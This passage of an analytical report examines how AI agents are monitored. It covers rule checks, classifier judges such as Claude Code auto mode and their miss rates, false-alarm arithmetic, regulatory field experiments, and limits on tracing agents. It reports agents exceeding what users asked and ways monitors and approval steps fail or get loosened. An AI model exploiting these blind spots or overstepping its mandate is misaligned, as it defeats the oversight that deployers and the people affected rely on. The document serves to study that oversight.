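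A separate test helps explain this result. AI models had to say whether event B had followed event A in artificial logs, with gaps of 1 to 1,000 steps between the events. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about ten steps, and their accuracy fell close to guessing as the gap grew. The most advanced models handled this simple rule but declined similarly on a more complicated one. An agent that receives an invoice on Monday and pays it at the end of the month can easily take thousands of steps in between.

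However, the researchers produced the answer key for the audit test by running their own logic program with perfect labels, so the program's reasoning was correct by definition. They also gave it rules already written in formal language. The test shows that logic is the better tool once a rule is precise, but it does not measure how often a firm's rules are precise.

The researchers also tested three interventions: generating five possible next steps and choosing the one with the fewest predicted violations, reminding the agent of the rule at risk, and switching to a model instructed only to obey the rules. In every combination of model and environment, at least one of these reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance, though violations did not disappear. The researchers had picked agents weak enough to break rules fairly often.

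Sequence rules and content checks can catch different errors. In a small controlled experiment without an AI model, *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) paired a rule on the order of events with a check for forbidden content. The content check had no record of earlier approvals, so it couldn't enforce the order, and the sequence rule missed an error that the content check caught.

### What "97.6% fewer" measures

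Pathak and Jain report that their automated compliance-checking system reduced the share of violations that escaped by 97.6%, with a typical delay of under 200 milliseconds.

The researchers built an online shop in which five AI agents handled orders containing the personal data of EU citizens. They inserted 25 violations into each run of 500 operations, of four kinds: missing consent, biased outcomes, data leaving its permitted region and unauthorised access. Over ten runs, about four of the 250 violations went undetected. The researchers had chosen all the violation types and written rules for them. Any test that doesn't replay real incidents needs invented violations, but here the same people designed both the test and the system being tested.

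The 97.6% figure compares the new system with a dashboard with no automatic enforcement, which let 72.9% of violations escape. The dashboard took 15 seconds to detect a violation, long after the data had moved. The best of the other systems, a central gateway that checks every request, let 10.6% escape. The new system let 1.7% escape, which is 84% less than the gateway.

Much of the improvement came from tracking data as it moved between agents. Suppose the order agent passes a customer's address to the shipping agent, which passes it to an analytics agent on an American server. A tool that checks each handover separately would find nothing wrong. Pathak and Jain's system records where the data came from and checks the whole chain. The competing tools did not have this record, so the test shows the value of the record more than the weakness of those tools.

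The median delay was 127 milliseconds, and 99% of cases took less than 192 milliseconds. With 50 simulated agents, 99% took no more than 224 milliseconds, which is still fast enough to stop most actions a firm would worry about.

The 99.7% prevention rate reported for a second test, on 12,000 more realistic records, probably overstates the share of violations the system stopped. The roughly 37 violations it missed are 0.3% of all the records, and most records presumably contained no violation. If 5% did, as in the first test, the system missed about 6% of violations. About 15 of the 37 escaped because enforcement arrived within two milliseconds of the operation finishing.

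### AI models as judges

Many dangerous actions break no written rule, so the third kind of check uses another AI model to judge each action in context. The best-documented example is the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode screens an agent's actions. Fixed rules first allow tools that only read, and edits to files inside the project, which the user can reverse. Most other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block them. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive justification can't sway it. Its first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the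 first flagged.

Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. On 10,000 real actions by its own staff's agents, the first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% and the full system 0.4%. But the full system also missed more of the real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, 17% compared with 6.6% for the first stage. There were only 52 of these actions, so the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full system missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

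In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness with requests that left it unclear which files or jobs the user meant. Auto mode missed 81% of 142 actions that went too far, partly because some never reached the classifier. It also blocked 20% of the acceptable actions. The 17% and 81% miss rates each apply to a particular collection of dangerous actions, so neither is a general rate for auto mode. A deployer whose staff give vague instructions should expect a rate closer to 81%.

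A judge that reads only text has the same problem as a fixed rule when the harm comes from what a command sets off. Wu and colleagues ran 682 programming tasks that each contained a trap. Without any check, 19.7% ended in harm. With five text-based checks, the rate was between 14.8% and 18.8%, depending on the check. Their own system first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace and shows the judge what changed. With this system, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm. In a second test, each dangerous task had a harmless twin with the same request and command, and the system wrongly blocked 1% of the twins. One of the five text-based checks was auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, so its result applies to the design and not to the product Anthropic sells.

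Judging a long task as a whole is even harder. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could tell when a long-running agent had made a decision its user should hear about. Across three sets of tasks, one model working from the raw records caught 50% to 86% of the cases that warranted disclosure and wrongly flagged 22% to 40% of those that didn't.

Human approval is a poor baseline for judging monitors, at least when people are clicking through prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task where one permission request had been swapped for a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had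 no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic sells the product, but the gap is too large for these facts to explain all of it. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

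Suppose a large deployer's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are harmful. A check catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. It will flag nine or ten of the harmful actions, along with about 5,000 harmless ones. In general:

share of flags that are genuine = (harmful × catch rate) ÷ (harmful × catch rate + harmless × false-alarm rate)

Here, about one flag in 530 (9.5 ÷ 5,009.5) is for a harmful action. The check is accurate, but harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one, so even a small error rate on harmless actions produces far more false flags than correct ones.

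Tests tend to understate the share of false alarms because researchers include many violations. In Pathak and Jain's shop, one operation in twenty was a violation and the system wrongly flagged 0.9% of the rest, so about six flags in seven were genuine. If there were only ten violations in a million operations a day, the same system would raise about 9,000 false alarms and ten genuine ones daily. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, found that between 39% and 58% of alarms were false across four combinations of test data and monitor. The share would probably be far higher in live use, where harm is much rarer.

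Computer security teams have dealt with this problem for decades. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, cites one large operation in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

Raising the alarm threshold is of limited help. Yan and colleagues found that true and false alarms received similar scores, so a stricter cut-off would have discarded both. Checking fewer actions can help much more. If all ten harmful actions are among the 10,000 that move money, delete data or contact outsiders, checking only those 10,000 reduces false alarms from 5,000 to 50, and about one alarm in six is genuine. However, the firm has to know in advance which actions can do harm.

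### Blocking or alerting

The same 5,000 false alarms have very different costs depending on what a flag does.

If a person spends two minutes assessing each flag, reviewing a day's flags takes 167 hours, or 21 people working full-time to find nine or ten harmful actions. Anthropic's testers became less careful after 50 prompts, and each of these reviewers would assess about 240 flags a day.

If each flag blocks the action, nobody has to read anything, and the nine or ten harmful actions never happen. But the monitor also wrongly blocks one action in 200, so a task of 200 actions has a 63% chance of at least one false block. If a false block ended the task, the agent would be close to useless for long jobs. *CURA* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, found that stopping flagged runs outright lowered the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%, while handing them over avoided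 the loss. Auto mode instead tells the agent why it blocked the action and lets it try another way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. It refers to a person only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Blocking suits fast, irreversible actions even when almost every flag is a false alarm, as long as the agent can carry on with something else. Alerting works well only when a much higher share of flags are genuine.

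Wu and colleagues' trial run in a sealed copy gives the judge time to assess a command. The judge took about three seconds per command, which is slow compared with a fixed rule, but nothing in the real workspace changed in the meantime. This works for files and databases but not for a bank transfer, because a sealed copy of the wholesaler's computer does not contain the bank. Undoing changes afterwards did worse. When the agent had a tool that showed it its changes after each command and let it reverse them, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm, slightly more than with no check. Wu and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a password once it has been sent out.

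Whatever the firm chooses, it has to keep measuring the false-alarm rate. *CURA* reports that this rate tripled when the researchers applied the same monitor, with the same threshold, to a different and more advanced model. A deployer that updates its agent's model could go from 5,000 false alarms a day to 15,000 without changing the monitor.

### Which legal duties fit into code

Alamdari and colleagues give the example rule "Do not process a transaction above $10,000 without human authorization", which is almost a program already because it specifies a number, an event and the order of steps. Most legal duties mix a part like this with a part that needs judgement. The table splits some of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems (those that affect people's rights, safety or access to services) into these two parts, drawing on Kaptein and colleagues' reading of the Act. The last row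 is a duty not to discriminate, which Pathak and Jain turned into a number.

| Duty | What software can check | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logging | Every action has an entry and nobody has altered it | Which events matter and how much personal data to keep |
| Human oversight | An approval came before the action | Whether the reviewer understood the case and felt free to refuse |
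| Documentation | The fields for purpose, owner and risk class contain something | Whether the contents are true |
| Risk management | The estimated number of violations stays below a limit | What limit is acceptable |
| Accuracy and robustness | Measured errors stay below a threshold | What level is appropriate for this use |
| Non-discrimination | The gap in outcomes between groups is below 0.15 | Whether that is the right measure, and whether a gap has a good reason |

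A firm can pass every check in the middle column and still fail in its duty. Kaptein and colleagues note that sending every agent action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of the oversight requirement while defeating its purpose. A reviewer with hundreds of requests a day approves them by habit, and the log fills with valid approvals. Commercial tools such as the one described in *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) can assemble logs into evidence packages arranged by article of the Act. These packages make an inspector's work easier, but they provide evidence only about the checks in the middle column.

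Judgement is also needed to assign the labels that a rule relies on, even when the rule looks easy to automate. Pathak and Jain automated the rule "Personal data of EU citizens must stay in the EU", but about 13 of the 37 escapes in their larger test involved data that the software could not confidently classify as personal or not, with confidence scores between 0.48 and 0.52. An order number is not personal data on its own but may become so next to a delivery address. The software applied the rule correctly to whatever label it received, but choosing the right label was a legal question.

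Alamdari and colleagues add that translating a duty into a formula involves choosing whose interests count, and that a vague rule may have no good translation. Negligence law's duty of reasonable care is an extreme case because the standard for AI agents is still unsettled, so a deployer has no finished rule to code. The deployer can instead code the precautions it expects a court to look for, such as a second approval for new bank accounts, and later use the log to prove they were running.

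## Field experiments on monitoring, inspections and audits in other industries

Tests of monitoring software provide little evidence of how firms behave when they know they are being watched. No experiment has yet compared monitoring with after-the-fact penalties for AI agents, so the closest causal evidence comes from factories and trucks. Economists have run two randomised experiments on industrial plants in India. Two studies of US rules are close to experiments because the rules affected only some days or companies.

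### Watching one day in six

The US Clean Air Act limits the amount of fine particles in outdoor air. If a county exceeds the limit, its factories face stricter permits and the local government can lose federal money for roads. Yet between 2001 and 2013, about 42% of the monitors that check compliance ran only one day in six, because someone had to collect each filter and send it to a laboratory. A site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. The Environmental Protection Agency published the monitoring dates before each year began, so anyone could look up when the monitors would be off.

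Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite measurements to compare pollution on monitored days with pollution on the five days in every six when monitors were off. Weather and ordinary business don't follow a six-day cycle, so any difference most likely comes from the monitoring schedule. In the areas around 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% after months in which pollution had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and it disappeared when the air was much cleaner than the limit. With a 7% gap, a county with 16 micrograms on unmonitored days would record about 15 and appear to comply.

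Zou found no gap around sites with daily monitors. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. But there was still a clear response at sites far from any daily monitor.

The one-day-in-six monitors reduced pollution. When 490 of these sites closed, pollution rose on the days the monitor would have run and barely changed on other days, so polluters had not simply moved their emissions to unmonitored days. But a 1.6% reduction on one day in six averages less than 0.3% across all days. Zou could not observe the same county under two schedules, so the study doesn't measure how much cleaner daily monitoring would have made the air.

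Local governments seem to have organised some of this. They bear part of the penalty and see the readings long before any factory does. Across 346 areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less, on a monitored day. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so other polluters must have responded too. Large gaps between monitored and unmonitored days were more common where wood-product plants employed many people. These plants run at about 60% of capacity and can postpone a day's work, which a coal power station cannot do cheaply. A firm that runs AI agents has even more freedom than a wood-product plant, since it can tighten an agent's permissions the day before an audit and loosen them the day after.

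Daily monitoring is also less useful if the people being monitored can switch the monitor off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested whether more than 1,300 US pollution monitors went offline on days when the local government had issued an alert based on its own pollution forecast. They found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas. AI deployers usually keep their own logs, so an auditor should check when logging stopped as well as what the logs contain.

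### Auditors who depend on their clients

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors charged about $480 on average, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the samples.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. For two years, these plants had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.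 In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles. Re-checks found that 59% of the same plants exceeded it. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

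The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. The result therefore can't be due to better auditors and is probably due to the change in incentives. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

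The plants also became cleaner. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures the typical spread of readings). Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

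The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had their own effect, but everyone in the new system received them at the same time. Randomly assigning auditors to plants would probably not have been enough on its own, since a plant could still have offered its auditor a side payment.

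Chinese cities may have found a legal way to do something similar. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) studies cities that don't choose the firms running their air monitoring stations but can buy other services from them. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time a city signed such a contract, which suggests that the purchases bought more favourable treatment. A company that audits an AI deployer while selling it consulting or monitoring software would have the same conflict of interest. Who appoints and pays the auditor is also a question for independent audits of AI developers.

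### More inspections, few penalties

Accurate measurement changed behaviour in Gujarat partly because the regulator was willing to punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten. Zou's study includes more than 800 US sites that measured hazardous air pollutants, mostly on the same six-day schedule, but with no legal limit on the readings. Pollution around these sites was no lower on monitored days.

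Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of Indian plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. They attribute this to the random visits finding fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When it chose which plants to inspect, the regulator visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times.

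The earlier audit study helps explain why finding extreme violators matters so much. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant's pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was above ten times the limit. This fits the audit experiment, where the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

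Suppose that a shutdown costs a plant €100,000 and that reducing its pollution to the legal limit costs €30,000 a year. If the plant is slightly over the limit, one inspection a year creates an expected loss of at most €10,000. A second inspection raises this to €20,000, which is still less than the cost of complying. The extra inspection therefore gives the plant no financial reason to comply unless the regulator also becomes more willing to punish moderate violations.

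In a model that Duflo and colleagues fitted to the inspection data, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits. That figure comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experiment's finding that random visits did little. Regulators face a tradeoff because random checks are harder to anticipate, while targeted checks find more of the worst offenders. Better information would ease this tradeoff. The regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, and in the model, improving it would reduce emissions. For AI agents, telemetry reports could help a regulator choose which deployers to visit, even if the reports arrive too late to stop any particular action.

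### Fewer hours violations, but no fewer crashes

Since December 2017, US rules have required nearly all heavy trucks to carry an electronic device that records drivers' working hours. These records are much harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The Transportation Department expected the devices to prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue.

*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) compared small trucking carriers, which mostly had to install monitoring devices because of a new federal rule, with eight large carriers that had installed them years earlier. It used four million roadside inspections and all federally recorded crashes from January 2017 to September 2018. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, carriers with a single truck committed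 43% fewer hours-of-service violations after the rule took effect, but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding and following too closely. Crashes among small carriers did not fall and may have risen.

The likely reason is how these drivers are paid. In MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which describes an earlier version of the analysis, the three researchers point out that most of them earn more when they deliver more. A driver who can no longer work illegal hours can protect that income by driving faster, which the device doesn't monitor.

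The same article gives some evidence on penalties. Before the rule, 10.6% of inspections of independent owner-operators found a deliberate hours violation. The share fell to 8.0% during the first months of light enforcement and to 6.0% after regulators increased the penalties in April 2018. This pattern is consistent with monitoring achieving more when violations have consequences, although other things could have changed in April. Violations may have persisted because drivers still faced few roadside inspections.

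Small and large carriers differ in many ways, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised experiment. The researchers adjusted for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but their data cover less than nine months after the rule took effect. The Transportation Department later reviewed the rule and also found that hours violations had fallen, but it found the effect on safety hard to judge, as FreightWaves describes in *DOT: 'Confounding factors' hindering safety analysis of ELD mandate*. The evidence is strong that compliance improved, fairly strong that crashes did not quickly fall as expected, and weak that the rule made roads more dangerous.

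The researchers had suggested making the hours rules more flexible. *Supporting America's Truck Drivers* (2026), from the federal trucking regulator FMCSA, describes two pilot programmes to test whether drivers are safer with more control over their schedules. The agency has also kept an exemption for trucks from before the 2000 model year, so carriers can still avoid the devices by using older trucks.

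A rule for AI agents could go wrong in a similar way. If the law required a person's approval for every tenth payment, a deployer could combine a hundred invoices into one payment run and need far fewer approvals. Its log would show full compliance, even though each approval covered more money and got less attention. A regulator would need to track misdirected payments as well as approvals to notice the problem.

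### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

The comparison is strongest for the firms that run the agents. A plant manager, a truck owner and an AI deployer can all save money by skipping a precaution, and each has the most reason to improve what a regulator can see and punish. These incentives don't depend on how fast the underlying technology works.

An agent's log can record every action at very little cost, whereas the US monitored air on only some days because each sample was expensive. Reviewing the log still takes time, so an auditor will usually read only part of it. But the auditor can choose which days to read after they have passed, when it is too late for the deployer to behave better on them. Air monitoring doesn't allow this, because each sample has to be collected on the day itself. The auditor can do this only if the deployer keeps complete logs for long enough.

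A second auditor of an AI agent can examine exactly the same actions as the first, which makes re-checking easier than it was in Gujarat. There, the typical re-check came ten days after the audit, and the plant might have been running differently by then. However, re-checking an agent's audit is harder if both auditors rely on records that the deployer produced, whereas the Gujarat engineers took their own samples.

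The comparison with AI agents fails for harms that happen quickly. All four studies measured how people behaved over months or years when they expected monitoring or punishment, and none measured whether a monitor stopped a harmful act already under way. A regulator that finds a polluting plant ten days late can still prevent most of that year's pollution, but finding a fraudulent payment that late may be useless. The studies are therefore most relevant to slow harms, such as biased hiring, and to whether a firm installs a blocking check. They provide no evidence on how well that check works once an agent has started paying the wrong people.

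The field experiments also provide no direct evidence about AI agents. Truck drivers sped up to protect their income, which agents don't have. A blocked agent may well look for another way to reach its goal, since developers train agents to complete tasks, but researchers have to test agents to establish that.

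## Agents in ordinary use: what can be seen, and by whom

Direct evidence about agents at work comes mainly from public registries of the tools people install for them and from the traffic of the companies that run the models. Both sources are large, but neither records whether an action caused harm.

### What the tools allow

An agent can act only through its tools, so the most popular tools give a rough idea of what agents can do. The dominant standard for connecting agents to tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. Programmers publish packages of one or more tools, called MCP servers, for anyone to download. For the UK AI Security Institute study *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, and found 19,388 packages containing 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February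 2026. An AI model sorted the tools by whether they read, reason or act, and human checkers agreed with it 81% of the time.

Stein had download counts for about a fifth of the packages. Tools that change something, such as a file or an account, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the period. Tools for open environments, such as a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50%, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that could act. The growth in tools for open environments makes monitoring harder, because it is much easier to write a sensible rule for a tool that only sends cryptocurrency than for a browser.

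Tools for finance and business management made up 18% of those published but only 4% of downloads, because software development tools dominated downloads. The number of packages that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. More such tools are therefore available, but Stein could not observe whether any agent used them after they were installed. The count also leaves out tools that firms build for themselves, which probably include many of those connected to company bank accounts.

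### How often a person is involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines 998,481 tool calls, sampled at random from other companies' use of Claude in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls because privacy rules kept staff from reading them. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

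The 73% figure could be too high or too low. When Anthropic checked by hand, it found that Claude had sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some customers may also review an agent's work later, in systems that Anthropic can't see. The phrase "in some way" covers many kinds of involvement. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists positions that a person in the loop might hold, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, and notes that asking someone after an irreversible act only notifies them and gives them no control over it. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex.

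At an irreversible share of 0.8%, the agent in the earlier example, which takes 4,800 actions in a working day, would take about 38 irreversible ones. Sampling calls rather than tasks also lowers the figure. Suppose one agent makes 500 reversible edits to a program while another makes four calls, the last of which emails a customer. Only 0.2% of the calls are irreversible, but half of the tasks contain one. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's sample, so an agent that pays suppliers or answers customers probably has a much higher share. The published shares also don't show how many of the irreversible actions had a person involved, which matters most for catching them in time.

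Anthropic could follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be right. But the interruptions are weak evidence that users catch dangerous actions, because users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic has since made auto mode the default in Claude Code, so users now probably approve fewer actions themselves.

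Newer data from OpenAI suggest that people are paying less attention to each agent. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work. Weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at the same time at least once. The share of individual users who delegated a task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. In May, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*, more than 70% of users delegated a task that would take a person over an hour. These figures estimate how long a person would need, not how long the agent ran unwatched. Almost every OpenAI employee used Codex, compared with 17.3% of OpenAI's business users and under 1% of its individual users, so the company's own staff are a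 poor guide to ordinary firms.

### What the usage records miss

A classifier counts only what someone has told it to look for. Claude scored each call for risk from 1 to 10, and autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2. A call that rejects one job applicant would presumably score low too, even if the agent had rejected every applicant over fifty. The records can also include apparent harm that never happened. Anthropic believes many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were security tests, and it can't tell whether the trades Claude ordered went through. It also dropped groups of actions that came from too few customers, which protects privacy but removes unusual deployments from the data, and a rare and very large harm might start in one of those.

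Each company sees only its own platform. Stein's download counts may include people who run their own models, but they don't distinguish these people from everyone else. Surveys cover many platforms, but they record what managers say. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes an August survey of organisations with autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Practice is unlikely to have changed that much in a month, so some of the drop may come from differences in who answered.

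### What developers disclose about monitoring

A firm choosing an agent would want to know whether it can monitor and stop the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions. Twelve had no usage monitoring, or only told users when they reached a usage limit. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four had none even though they ran autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

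These counts are based on documentation, and an agent may have controls that its developer never described. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A deployer may get better answers in a sales meeting, but an outsider has to rely on public information.

### Four views of one payment

When the wholesaler's agent pays an invoice, the developer, the deployer, the bank and the regulator each see different information about the payment. The table shows what each of them can see for the five kinds of harm, assuming that the agent runs on the developer's own service.

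| Kind of harm | Developer | Deployer | Website or bank acted upon | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, irreversible action | Sees the instruction, but may not know it is wrong | Can check it against its own records | Sees a valid request, perhaps to an odd account | Learns of it later, if someone reports it |
| Intrusion into another network | Often visible in the agent's commands | Visible if someone reads the log | The target may see traces, but not who is behind them | Learns of it if the target or developer reports it |
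| Slow harm, visible in aggregate | Hard to see, since outcomes are missing | Visible in its own totals | Sees only its own dealings | Visible if firms send comparable totals |
| Harm visible only to the victim | Rarely visible | Visible through complaints | Rarely visible | Visible through complaints |
| Rare, very large harm | May see the same fault across customers | Sees its own small part | May see a surge, but not the cause | Could combine reports, if they arrive in time |

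The developer serves thousands of customers with one model, so it may see a new attack in many places at once. It has more trouble following one customer's activity over time. Anthropic, for example, has no reliable way to link a customer's separate requests into one session. Records also expire. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so if an agent made biased hiring decisions for a year, most of the logs would be gone by the end.

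The deployer is best placed to recognise a wrong payment because it knows whether it ordered the goods and which account the supplier normally uses, but it must first know that the agent exists. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) examines agents that employees install on company computers without permission. The tools on such a machine run with the employee's own access rights, so a file server may record only that the employee opened a file. The paper's detector looks for the settings files that agents leave behind, but misses tools set up inside a single project folder.

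A deployer can also overestimate how firmly an approval step is enforced. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) points out that software enforces some approval steps, while others depend only on a written instruction to stop. The paper studies "skills", reusable instruction files that can loosen or tighten oversight. An employee who downloads a skill to save time may therefore change how closely the firm supervises its agent. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users used skills.

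The bank sees an account number, an amount and a time. With these it can question a first payment to a new account, and unlike the developer, it can refuse to move the money.

The regulator depends on information others send it, though it can add public data. Stein's study was part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. The Bank of England could use a jump in payment tools to decide which firms to question, but the jump would not identify individual bad payments.

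The customer affected by an agent's actions has the least information about them. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public items about agents and found that evidence of what an agent did was much easier to inspect than evidence that anyone could intervene, repair the damage or challenge the result. Someone whose claim an agent has wrongly refused needs the second kind of evidence.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

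A bank or website that has been harmed needs to find out whose agent was responsible. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) notes that this makes it harder for retailers to detect fraud and to work out who is responsible when something goes wrong.

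Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, with a digital signature that the website could verify against a key OpenAI had published. A valid signature proves which product sent the request. To find the person behind it, the website has to ask OpenAI, which has to match the request to an account and then the account to a customer. This fails if the log has expired or the account holder gave a false name. Ansari notes that the big providers authenticate accounts but do not all do the full identity checks that financial regulation requires. Some providers also sign records of an agent's tool calls, but mainly for their own checks. A version that outsiders could verify is not yet in use.

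Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant, so the rules that websites set for automated crawlers should not apply. Amazon has threatened legal action over Comet's failure to identify itself. Perplexity's argument has some force on whether a website may turn an agent away, but much less on who pays for damage. A court can usually name a human assistant who caused damage, but may not be able to name who is behind an agent.

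Identification helps mainly with penalties, because it makes the responsible firm easier to find. It doesn't stop a payment or establish that the payment was wrong.

### Models on private machines

All of this assumes that a company runs the model for the user. When someone runs an open model on their own computer, no provider keeps a log, checks an account or can switch the agent off. This need not matter much for an honest firm. The wholesaler, for example, could run a downloaded model behind the same gateway and recorder and keep its own complete log. But the lack of a provider is a serious problem when the person running the agent is careless or means harm.

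In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that developers of open models often cannot observe incidents, so reports should come from everyone in the deployment chain. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available local models could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) and adapt its strategy as it spread. In a real attack, the first records would probably come from the victims' machines.

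Penalties suffer as well, because the fine needed to deter someone who is very hard to trace is more than most individuals could pay.

Ansari rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling AI in use, and the ratings depend heavily on who runs the model. Fifteen of the mechanisms rely on technology that major providers already sell. Thirteen are rated adequate against a user with few resources, but against a state that runs its own models, none is rated adequate and seventeen are rated inadequate. Usage metering, account identity, licensing, output filters, location limits, action permissions, sandboxes and off-switches all fail against such a state because it works outside the platform that applies them.

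Ansari did not rate private machines separately, but the same reasoning applies to them, since an individual with a downloaded model is also outside the platform. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, based largely on company documentation. A second rater scored the readiness of seven mechanisms and gave five of them the same score as Ansari.

Limits on the rate of use, signed tool calls, and hardware that certifies which model it ran remain partly effective against the state. Rate limits work against it because an operator who wants commercial scale still has to go through a platform, unlike someone with one computer. Signatures and certificates help only if the party receiving them requires them. A bank could refuse automated payment requests that carry no signature, but an agent posing as a person in a browser would get around that. Holding every first payment to a new account for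 a day would work whether a person, a hosted agent or a downloaded model had requested it.

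## Financial markets: trading checks, audit trails and fines

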